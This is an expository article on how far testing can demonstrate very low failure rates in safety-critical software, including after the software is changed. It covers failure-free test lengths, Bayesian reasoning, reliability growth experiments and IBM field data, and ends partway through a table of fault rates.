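# What testing can show about very rare failures in a changed system

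## Failure rates and what it means to demonstrate one

Software reliability assessment is the branch of engineering that studies how often a computer system will fail in use and what evidence could support an estimate of that rate. It matters most where a failure can kill people, as in flight controls, railway signalling or the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Regulators and manufacturers set numerical limits on how often such systems may fail, and some limits are so low that a person could watch one system for a lifetime and not expect to see it fail. Finding out whether a particular system meets such a limit is much harder than writing the limit into a specification.

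Two papers from the early 1990s worked out how hard it is to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, studied programs that control aircraft and similar equipment in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), working in London and Pisa, studied the same question for complex systems generally in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They found that a test without failures supports only the claim that the system fails, on average, no more than about once in the length of the test. Failure rates far below one in a million hours therefore generally cannot be demonstrated before a system goes into use.

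Three decades later, *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) still starts from that premise. The problem returns whenever somebody changes the system, because the new version has not run the hours that the old one did.

### Faults, failures and where the randomness comes from

A fault is a defect in a design or a program. A failure is an occasion on which the system does the wrong thing in use, because some input or internal state triggers a fault. For example, a billing program whose author forgot about leap years contains a fault from the first day, but it doesn't fail until 29 February. If the firm replaces the program before then, the failure never happens. People call both faults and failures "bugs", which does no harm until failures become very rare. The distinction then matters a good deal, because the number of faults that programmers have found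 is a poor guide to how often the remaining ones will cause failures.

Software can have a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out as hardware does, because its inputs are unpredictable. Butler and Finelli accept that a program's faults are there from the beginning and that it either meets its specification or fails to. To that extent, they write, software reliability is "meaningless". But in an aircraft, for example, sensors feed the program numbers that depend on the weather, the load and the pilot. The program gives a right or wrong answer for each input, and nobody can say when an input that leads to a wrong answer will next turn up.

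Engineers conventionally divide failures into "random" ones, caused by worn or broken hardware, and "systematic" ones, caused by design faults. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) argues that this division misleads people into believing that design failures don't need to be described with probabilities. The path from fault to failure is systematic, in that a program that failed once on a given input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. But the input arrives by chance, so the failures also occur by chance. In practice, even the repeatable part can be hard to see, because a failure may depend on what other programs on the same machine were doing.

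A small model turns this into a rate per hour. Suppose that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and that K inputs arrive per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Kp.

The approximation is very good when p is tiny and the number of inputs is large. λ is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Control programs commonly run 10 to 100 cycles per second, so K is large and p has to be tiny. For a program that takes 10 inputs per second, with an allowed failure chance of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculate p = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one wrong answer in about 360 trillion.

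The model makes the tester's task look easier than it is. It treats p as constant, whereas a real program may be more likely to fail late in a mission than early. Butler and Finelli point out that this would make the task harder, since the tester would have to estimate a separate figure for each moment of the mission. A fault may also corrupt the program's internal state without immediately affecting the output, so that the wrong answer appears many inputs later.

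### Stating a claim and testing it

A failure rate suits a system that runs continuously, such as a flight controller. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, so a better measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Littlewood gives a required pfd of 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands, for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

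There are other measures, and choosing between them takes judgement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a planned American air traffic control system that was allowed three seconds of downtime a year. They say this total alone can mislead, because a few long outages are probably less dangerous in air traffic control than many short ones. They note that flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight makes more sense than a rate per hour. Measured per hour, an airline flying ten-hour routes would look safer than one flying one-hour routes with identical software.

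The most direct evidence for any of these figures is failure-free testing, which means running the system under realistic conditions for a stated time and observing no failure. It is difficult both to make the conditions realistic and to observe whether a failure has occurred.

Realistic conditions are those of the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. For a cash machine, that mix is mostly small withdrawals, with an occasional worn card or dropped connection. A statistical test has to draw its cases from the mix in about the right proportions, otherwise nobody can infer a failure rate from the result. Engineers tested the primary protection software at Sizewell B intensively, but Littlewood reports that the tests used in its evaluation did not statistically represent real demands, and so supported no direct claim about reliability. Statistical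 testing came after licensing. Reliability also depends on the environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood knew of no method for converting a result from one environment into a prediction for another.

Observing a failure requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the system's output was right. For a program that computes square roots, the oracle can square the answer and compare. For a flight controller in a gusty crosswind, it may be a second simulation or an engineer reading traces, and either can be mistaken. Butler and Finelli observe that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. Computing has since become far cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests, but question whether the test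 equipment and the oracle deserve complete trust. If an oracle cannot recognise one kind of wrong answer, longer testing will not reveal it.

Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claimed failure rate, and is separate from the rate itself. "99 percent confidence that the pfd is no worse than one in a thousand" includes both, and Littlewood calculates that supporting it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. A tester who can't run that many can accept less confidence in the same claim or make a weaker one.

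It is tempting to look only at the claim. An example in Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows why that goes wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10 percent prove much worse, at one in a hundred. Somebody who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

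0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about one in a thousand. The impressive figure contributes almost nothing to that sum. Had the good models been a hundred times better still, the passenger's risk would have stayed where it was. Strigini chose the numbers for illustration, and real doubt about certified airliners may be much smaller than 10 percent, but it is not zero. As reminders of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

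### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known extreme requirement is that an airliner have less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours. The FAA, the American regulator, gives the history of this figure in an appendix to its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority was preparing to certify Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in ten million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and allowed each a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a hundredth of the target.

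The famous number is therefore a rough accident rate, multiplied by a rough share and divided by a round guess. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and keeps it because service experience with it, alongside other design rules, has been acceptable. The agency cautions that the figure does not forecast accident rates and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. No single failure is allowed to lead to catastrophe, however improbable an engineer calculates it to be.

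The requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not overly cautious. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if 1,000 aircraft are in service for 30 years, this rate gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs. The figure is right if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, which gives the fleet a hundred million hours in total. That is a one in ten chance of losing an airliner to one system, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. If all hundred failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the expected number of catastrophes in the same fleet would be ten.

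Other industries have requirements at least as strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety-critical processor for urban trains that must fail with a probability of less than 10⁻¹² per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years of continuous running. In 2011 they found that requirements were still getting stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a reactor proposed for Britain, had a required pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Sizewell B, in which a simple hard-wired system backs up the software.

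Butler and Finelli sort failure rates into three bands, shown here with the average time between failures for a single system that never stops.

| Band | Failure rate per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | above 10⁻³ | less than about six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high reliability | below 10⁻⁷ | more than about 1,100 years |

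The airliner figure, at about 114,000 years, lies well inside the last band. The boundaries between bands are only a convenience, and nothing special happens at 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers credited them with a hard limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though they had set none. The lowest figure anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can practically collect.

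For software, regulators and standards writers have mostly avoided the problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the airliner requirement excluded software faults. In its current guidance, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a planned programme of checks on requirements, design and code that is stricter when the possible consequences are worse. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommend statistical testing but recognise that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

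Littlewood and Strigini object that if the one-in-a-billion limit came from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, it would have to cover every cause of failure, including design faults. That seems right, because a failure caused by a fault in the code is as dangerous to passengers as the same failure from any other cause.

### Achieving a rate and demonstrating it

Engineers may still be able to build systems that fail only once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between specifying a requirement, building a system that achieves it, and validating the system, which means gaining justified confidence that it does. A new flight controller might have the required failure rate on its first day in service, but its makers would not know until it had flown for a very long time. Littlewood grants that the service records of recent civil aircraft bore out what their makers had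 claimed beforehand, but adds that no less competent engineers were responsible for the Ariane 5 rocket disaster.

The original requirement for the primary protection software at Sizewell B was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. The experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported only 10⁻³, and a review of the safety case for the whole plant showed that 10⁻³ was enough. The claimed pfd therefore rose tenfold, although the software's actual reliability had not changed.

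Littlewood and Strigini reject two views held by some practitioners. One is that probabilities don't belong in arguments about design faults, and that demanding them tempts people into self-delusion. The other is that certifying a system without demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ must be correct, since nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini see it as a benefit that a probabilistic argument can show there are only limited grounds for confidence before a system goes into use, because the public then learns what risk it is accepting.

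Demonstrating a failure rate becomes harder when the system changes, even if the change is a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the damage a bad fix can do has no upper limit. A programmer who removes a fault that would have caused a failure once in a century may introduce one that causes a failure every week. In Littlewood's view, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. Aviation practice is more flexible. For a modified aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The outcome may range from a statement that the old analysis still holds to a new plan for showing compliance.

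An assessor must decide how much of the old version's good record can count as evidence for the new one. The question is the same whether engineers made the change or the system made it, as an AI agent that upgrades itself would. Under Littlewood's rule, none of the old record counts. How demanding this is depends on how long the new version must run.

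## How long a test without failures must run

Simple algebra gives the length of the shortest test that can support a claimed failure rate, assuming that the failure rate is constant, the tests resemble real use and the oracle catches every failure. Making all three assumptions at first is useful because it shows that the test must be very long even when they hold.

### The formula

If a system has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Suppose that engineers want to show that the rate is below some limit λ₀, and that their system has just completed T hours without a failure. They may simply have been lucky. A system whose rate was exactly λ₀ would have got through the same test with probability e^(−λ₀T), and a worse system would have had a smaller chance. If the engineers choose T so that this probability is only 5 percent, a failure-free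 test gives them 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ₀. For any confidence C,

e^(−λ₀T) = 1 − C, and therefore T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below λ₀ per hour takes about 3/λ₀ hours without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, it takes about 4.6/λ₀ hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, it must therefore run for about three million hours without failing, which is 342 years for a single machine.

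For a system that acts only on demand, the tester counts demands. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p handles n demands correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same reasoning gives n ≈ 3/p for 95 percent confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions and gives, for example, 30,000 demands for a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar table with figures ten times as large, because it sorts systems into bands of failure rates and sizes the test for the lowest rate in each band. In the copy of that table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one entry requires fewer hours for 99 percent confidence than for 95 percent, which must be a misprint.

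Lowering the limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten makes the test ten times longer. Raising the confidence adds much less, because the test's length depends on confidence only through a logarithm. In *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment*, White (2021) wants the confidence to match the claim, so that if the system may fail once in a billion flights, the chance that the test result is misleading is also one in a billion. This takes about 21 billion trials, seven times as many as 95 percent confidence would. If each trial is a ten-hour flight, White calculates that 7,000 airliners, roughly the American commercial fleet, would have to fly continuously for 3,000 years without one failure.

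The formula protects people who rely on the system, but a system that meets its limit can easily fail the test. A controller that just meets the limit, failing once in a million hours on average, has only a 5 percent chance of completing the three-million-hour test without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. To be 95 percent sure of passing, a developer needs a system with a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system breaks its limit. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but must then run the system for 4.7 million hours.

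### Running many copies

The formula uses only the total test hours, so a tester can split them among identical copies of the system. The table shows how long a test without failures must run to give 95 percent confidence.

| Claimed limit per hour | Total hours | One copy | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | about 4 months | 3 hours |
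| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | about 4 months |

The number of copies a tester can run depends on what each one costs. Butler and Finelli were considering fault-tolerant systems, which carry spare components so that they can survive breakdowns, and thought the expense would rarely let anyone test more than ten copies. Ten copies running for a year accumulate about 88,000 hours. If none fails, the test supports an upper limit of about one failure in 29,000 hours.

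Their own calculation uses a different kind of test, which runs until something fails. Their requirement is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, so the average time to failure must be ten billion hours. With n copies running at once, the first failure should come after ten billion hours divided by n.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
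| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives little evidence about a system's failure rate. Suppose the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli calculate that the risk of accepting a system ten times too unreliable is then more than 50 percent. To reduce that risk to about 1 percent, the tester must wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies of the system running. A failure-free test with the same 1 percent risk would need less than a sixth of the running time, but it would reject 37 percent of the systems that just met the requirement.

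*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* objects to replacing a long test of one copy with short tests of many copies. Running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them would last two hours. This objection is serious wherever a fault can cause a failure only after enough time has elapsed. Assuming a constant failure rate means assuming that no such faults exist.

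Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the hours must also come from a single version of the software. A firm that runs 1,000 copies around the clock and updates them every month accumulates about 730,000 hours on each version. If no copy fails, the firm can claim with 95 percent confidence that the version fails no more than about once in 240,000 hours. Under this rule the count restarts at zero with each update, so ten years without a failure support no stronger claim about the current version than one month does.

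### Testing faster than real time

A tester who is short of copies can try to feed inputs to the system faster than they would arrive in real use. Let R be the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in service, t the length of a mission in hours and P the allowed chance of failure per mission. One mission contains Kt inputs. A system that just meets the requirement therefore gives a wrong answer about once in Kt/P inputs, and the expected time until the tester sees one is

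D = RKt / P.

Butler and Finelli apply this to the earlier requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, with each test input taking a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

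The test time in the last row is so short because a billion ten-hour missions contain only about 14 million inputs if one arrives each month. A failure-free test at 95 percent confidence takes three times as long as the table shows. For a system that acts once a day, that is about four years on one computer, or two weeks if a hundred computers share the work.

None of this helps with a flight controller. The aircraft needs at least ten answers a second, so the tester can't reduce K and can only try to reduce R. Butler and Finelli give several reasons why that is difficult. Designers of real-time systems usually use the computer's full capacity, which leaves little room to run the program faster. Systems with fewer inputs tend to do more work on each one, so the figures in the lower rows of the table are optimistic. A person or program must also check each answer.

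Checking the results can be by far the slowest part of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes automated tests of a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core got through about a million test cases per second when running the algorithm alone, but only 320 per second when also running the oracle that checked the results, an executable version of the algorithm's formal specification. At the slower speed, a 32-core machine could still take less than a day to try every possible input to a program that reads three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which would make statistics unnecessary.

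Butler and Finelli's flight controller is allowed one wrong answer in about 360 trillion, so a failure-free test at 95 percent confidence needs roughly 10¹⁵ inputs. At the speeds above, a 32-core machine would take about 13 months to run them without checking the answers and about 3,300 years with checking. A hundred thousand cores could do the checked test in about a year, which would be expensive but conceivable. Testing a real flight controller would be harder, because each input depends on how the aircraft responded to the last output, so the test equipment must simulate the aircraft as well.

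Reactor protection is a much easier case. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated, with high confidence, that the software at Sizewell B met its required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. If such a system faces one real demand a year, the 4,600 demands needed for 99 percent confidence represent 4,600 years of operation, but simulating them at ten minutes each would take about a month.

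White hopes to make even the 21 billion flights manageable. No component would break down in most of them, so a laboratory could skip those and run only the rest, deliberately breaking components as often and in such combinations as their known failure rates predict. This saves an enormous amount of work, but it assumes that the system behaves correctly whenever all its components are sound, which is false if the software has a fault. The method may well settle how a system copes with broken hardware, but it does not help answer the question about design faults.

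### Starting with no knowledge of the failure rate

Ninety-five percent confidence describes how rarely a bad system would pass the test, but someone about to board an aircraft would rather know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation for this reason. Before seeing the test results, an assessor states a prior belief by giving a probability to each possible failure rate λ. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the results. After t₀ hours without a failure, that chance is e^(−λt₀), so the high rates lose nearly all their weight.

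The awkward step is to choose a prior belief for somebody who knows nothing. The most natural candidate breaks down when the test has no failures, because the resulting probabilities do not add up to a finite total. Littlewood and Strigini settle for giving every failure rate equal weight. The updated belief is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of survival over it gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

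If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, a system must first run that long without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission requires ten billion hours without failure, the same as Butler and Finelli's average time to failure.

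The two results agree because, with equal weight on every rate, the probability that λ is below λ₀ is 1 − e^(−λ₀t₀), which is exactly the confidence in the earlier formula. Littlewood and Strigini expect the classical and Bayesian methods to agree within a factor of ten unless the assessor has a strong prior belief. They also admit that equal weights are unrealistic. Nobody believes that a flight controller's failure rate is as likely to be between 1,000 and 1,001 per hour as between zero and one, but equal weights imply this.

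So they turn the problem round and work out what an observer would have to believe beforehand. Their system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for a thousand without failing. They describe prior beliefs with the gamma distribution, a flexible family with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The chance of surviving t more hours is then

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

This equals one half when, for example, a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An observer with those beliefs would have given the program a 45.8 percent chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and the thousand-hour test raised that to 50 percent. With another pair, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the observer starts at 49.9 percent, so the test barely raises the chance to reach 50 percent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes a program is a million-hour system after such a short test must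 have believed it before the test.

I would be a mistake to read this as a law about all observers.

The chance that a program lasts 1,001,000 hours from the start equals the chance that it passes the thousand-hour test multiplied by the chance that it then lasts another million hours. For the latter to be one half, an observer's initial belief that the program will last 1,001,000 hours must be half their initial belief that it will pass the test. An observer who was sure it would pass must therefore start near 50 percent. A sceptic who gave it an even chance of passing can start at 25 percent, and a passed test doubles that to 50 percent. But this sceptic must think that the program will probably either fail early or last for a very long time, and the initial 25 percent still needs a justification from somewhere other than the test.

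### What the calculation takes for granted

The assumption of a constant failure rate has attracted the most criticism. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If somebody starts it on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failing by 28 February 2020. The formula would then support a limit of about one failure in 11,700 hours, but the program will fail the next day. Another program in the paper keeps a count that overflows after 65,535 correct runs.

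Littlewood and Strigini reply that the leap-year test contains a textbook mistake, since the tester should have sampled from all the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022) likewise answers in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that such examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. They are right about the mathematics. About 4,400 simulated days drawn at random would have given a 95 percent chance of including a 29 February.

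This remedy works only if the tester knows that the date matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A long test with the satellites in range would not have revealed the problem, because nobody would have thought to vary the signal.

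A constant failure rate is most plausible when the system handles each demand independently of earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini defend this assumption for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands and one outcome can hardly affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood add that many such systems return to a known starting state after each demand. The assumption is harder to justify for programs whose behavior depends on earlier inputs, but a tester can sometimes treat a whole sequence of inputs as a single input.

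That solution can make an impressive record look much weaker. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of a hundred million hours without a failure. Under the solution, everything the operating system receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and any such sequence is very unlikely to have occurred twice. To apply the formula, the client would have to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could do this in practice.

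They insist that the inputs in the test must have exactly the same distribution as those in service. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. Service records usually leave this mode out. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even if the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

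The stronger the claim, the more realistic the tests must be. Suppose a system spends one hour in a million in some condition that the tests left out, and always fails there. Its failure rate is then at least one in a million hours, however long the test was. To claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the tester must be sure that no such condition takes up even a billionth of the system's operating time. For a fleet of 1,000 airliners that flies a hundred million hours in 30 years, a billionth of that time is six minutes.

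Doubt about the oracle limits confidence in a similar way. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the oracle, or the harness that feeds inputs to the program and records the outputs, cannot detect the failures that matter. If they can't be detected, the test is certain to show none of them, so a perfect result slightly raises the 1 percent. Without other evidence about the system, the tester can't get past about 99 percent confidence, even with a test a thousand times longer.

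Such doubts matter more now that computing is cheap. Littlewood and Strigini recall in their 2011 review that, in the early 1990s, the length of a feasible test determined what anyone could claim. Longer tests shrink the purely statistical doubt, so doubts about the harness and the oracle make up more of what remains. Littlewood and Strigini write that if they revised the 1993 paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence and on this kind of uncertainty.

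### One failure in a million hours

People often quote one failure in a million hours as the point beyond which testing is useless. Ladkin (2005) restates the 1993 example in that form, saying that testers need to be confident of such a rate before they begin. He says that even the best statistical testing can reach only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. This is optimistic for expensive equipment that runs in real time, since ten copies running for a year fall short of that figure. A firm with 1,000 copies could reach it in under two weeks, and one in a million hours in four months, if it did not change the software.

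The figure is wrong for systems that act on demand. A protection system with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ and one demand a year fails about once in nine million hours of plant operation, and testers have demonstrated that probability at Sizewell B.

Littlewood and Strigini had reason to deny that they ever set a numerical ceiling. They call it absurd to apply the same limits to all software-based systems, which range from nuclear protection systems with a few lines of code to the vast networks that manage air traffic.

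In their 2022 letter, they still hold that nobody can demonstrate some of the strictest levels of reliability in advance, and they expect this to remain true. That seems right for a complex system that runs continuously. An owner can buy more computers and run a longer test, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours also depends on what happens in those six minutes of a fleet's lifetime, so the owner has to know that the test included them.

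## What debugging experiments and service records show about rare and slow faults

A tester who can't run a system for millions of hours without a failure may still learn from the failures that do occur. Programs fail often during debugging, and usually fail less often after each repair. If the improvement follows a regular pattern, engineers could extend the pattern to predict the repaired program's reliability without testing it from scratch. Reliability growth models are formulas for making this prediction.

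Littlewood and Strigini regard these models as the most mature technique for assessing software reliability. No single model is accurate for every program, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will suit. But an engineer can check several models' past predictions for the same program and gradually learn which to trust. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes how Tandem Computers applied them to several releases to estimate how many failures customers might meet and whether the software was ready to ship. The models work well enough for modest goals like these. They are less trustworthy for predicting very low failure rates, because the pattern then has to continue far beyond anything the engineers have observed.

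### Debugging the same program fifty times

An ordinary project debugs a program once, which produces a single sequence of failures that could easily have come in a different order. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, instead debugged each program repeatedly from the same starting point. They worked for Boeing under a NASA contract, and their first study used six programs, written by two programmers who each worked on three problems.

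Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, describe the procedure and a second study with six more programs. Each program first had to pass a fixed set of test cases. A computer then fed it random inputs and compared its answers with those of an older program that people had used for some time. Whenever the program failed, the experimenters recorded which fault was responsible and how many inputs had passed since the last failure, then repaired the fault. They continued until they reached a stopping point, then restored the program's original faults and began again with new random inputs. They did this fifty times for each program.

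The faults differed enormously in how often they caused failures. *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (The Shape of Code, 2018) reports that in one program, one fault appeared on almost any input and another far less often. Some models of the time treated all faults as equally likely to cause a failure, and Nagel and Skrivan concluded that their results invalidated many of the popular models. They also found that each repair divided the failure rate by roughly the same factor, so the logarithm of the rate fell almost in a straight line as the number of repairs increased. Dunham and Pierce later found approximately the same pattern in radar tracking programs.

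Butler and Finelli took these figures for one of the six original programs, called A1:

| Fault, in order of discovery | Share of inputs that caused a failure |
|---|---|
| First | 98% |
| Second | 10.7% |
| Third | 0.26% |
| Fourth | 0.21% |
| Fifth | 0.12% |
| Sixth | 0.077% |

The program failed on almost every input at first, and on about one in 1,300 after six repairs. That is still far too often for a flight controller, which is allowed only one wrong answer in about 360 trillion.

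### Extending the line to the 23rd fault

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. If pₙ is the failure probability per input when the nth fault appears, the line is

ln pₙ = 0.2358 − 1.415n,

so each repair divides the failure probability by about 4.1. They then extended the line until it fell below the flight controller's limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This happens at the 24th fault, so the engineers would have to find and remove 23. On this line, the 23rd appears about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, the expected wait for that fault alone is 340,000 years, and the 22 before it add roughly another 110,000.

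The results for the other five programs were similar. Engineers would have to remove between 9 and 58 faults from each, and the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli repeated the exercise for a much easier system, which receives one input a minute and can be tested a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years.

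For comparison, a system that just meets the flight controller's requirement should run for 1.14 million years before it fails. Debugging A1 with a growth model would therefore save a little more than half that time, if the line held. The line would have to hold for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the six figures, which cover about three.

A1's figures give some reason to doubt the line. Most of the improvement came from the first two repairs. Between the third fault and the sixth, each repair divided the failure probability by only about 1.5. A line through the last four figures alone would reach the limit after about 68 repairs instead of 23, and the last fault would take more than a million years to appear. Six figures are too few to determine which line is right, but *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reports that most growth data flatten, with a brief period of frequent failures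 followed by a long period with a low, constant failure rate.

Nagel and colleagues had the much more modest aim of predicting only the rate of the next fault. One method's predictions fell inside the 95 percent confidence interval for the observed rate just 53 percent of the time. Another method's did so 67 percent of the time, but it generally predicted too low a rate, which makes a system look safer than it is. The observed rate did not exceed a deliberately cautious upper limit in any of the 14 cases. Predicting one fault ahead was difficult even in these controlled experiments, and reaching the flight controller's limit means predicting 18 ahead.

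Butler and Finelli assume only for the sake of argument that the line continues that far, and show that the testing would still take impossibly long. The program might also have had no faults left once the sixth was fixed, but its makers could not have learned this from the line.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

Real projects show the same slowing. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failures from tests of a military-style command and control system, using a growth model to estimate its mean time to failure after every tenth failure. The table gives some of their results. Both times are in the same units, so the ratio in the last column has none.

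| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. At that rate, making the system ten times as reliable would take about eighty times as much testing. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini write that they have consistently observed diminishing returns in their own work.

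The explanation is that frequent faults show themselves first. Following The Shape of Code, treat a program's failure rate as the sum of the rates of its separate faults. A fault that causes failures at a rate of r per hour has a probability e^(−rt) of staying hidden through t hours of testing. If engineers successfully repair every fault they see, its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

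r e^(−rt).

A fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is tiny if the fault causes failures often, because the engineers have almost certainly removed it by then. It is also tiny if the fault causes failures so rarely that it hardly matters. The worst remaining faults are those that cause about one failure in the time t that the engineers have already spent testing. The contribution peaks at a failure rate of r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), or about 0.37/t.

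A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). For a program with ten faults, engineers would need to test for about 3.7 billion hours to bring this limit down to one failure in a billion hours. Showing the same rate with 95 percent confidence from a failure-free test would take 3 billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini stress that better models cannot remove this difficulty, because a few failures contain so little information.

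### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence about rare faults comes from a 1984 study of IBM software by Edward Adams, who worked at the company. Adams's data covered design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures for nine of IBM's most widely used products.

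If 5,000 customers each run the same program for a year, one of them should encounter a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running time. Adams treated failures as random events in running time, with a different rate for each fault, and estimated how many faults had each rate. The table shows the averages over the nine products.

| Running time per failure from one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
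|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
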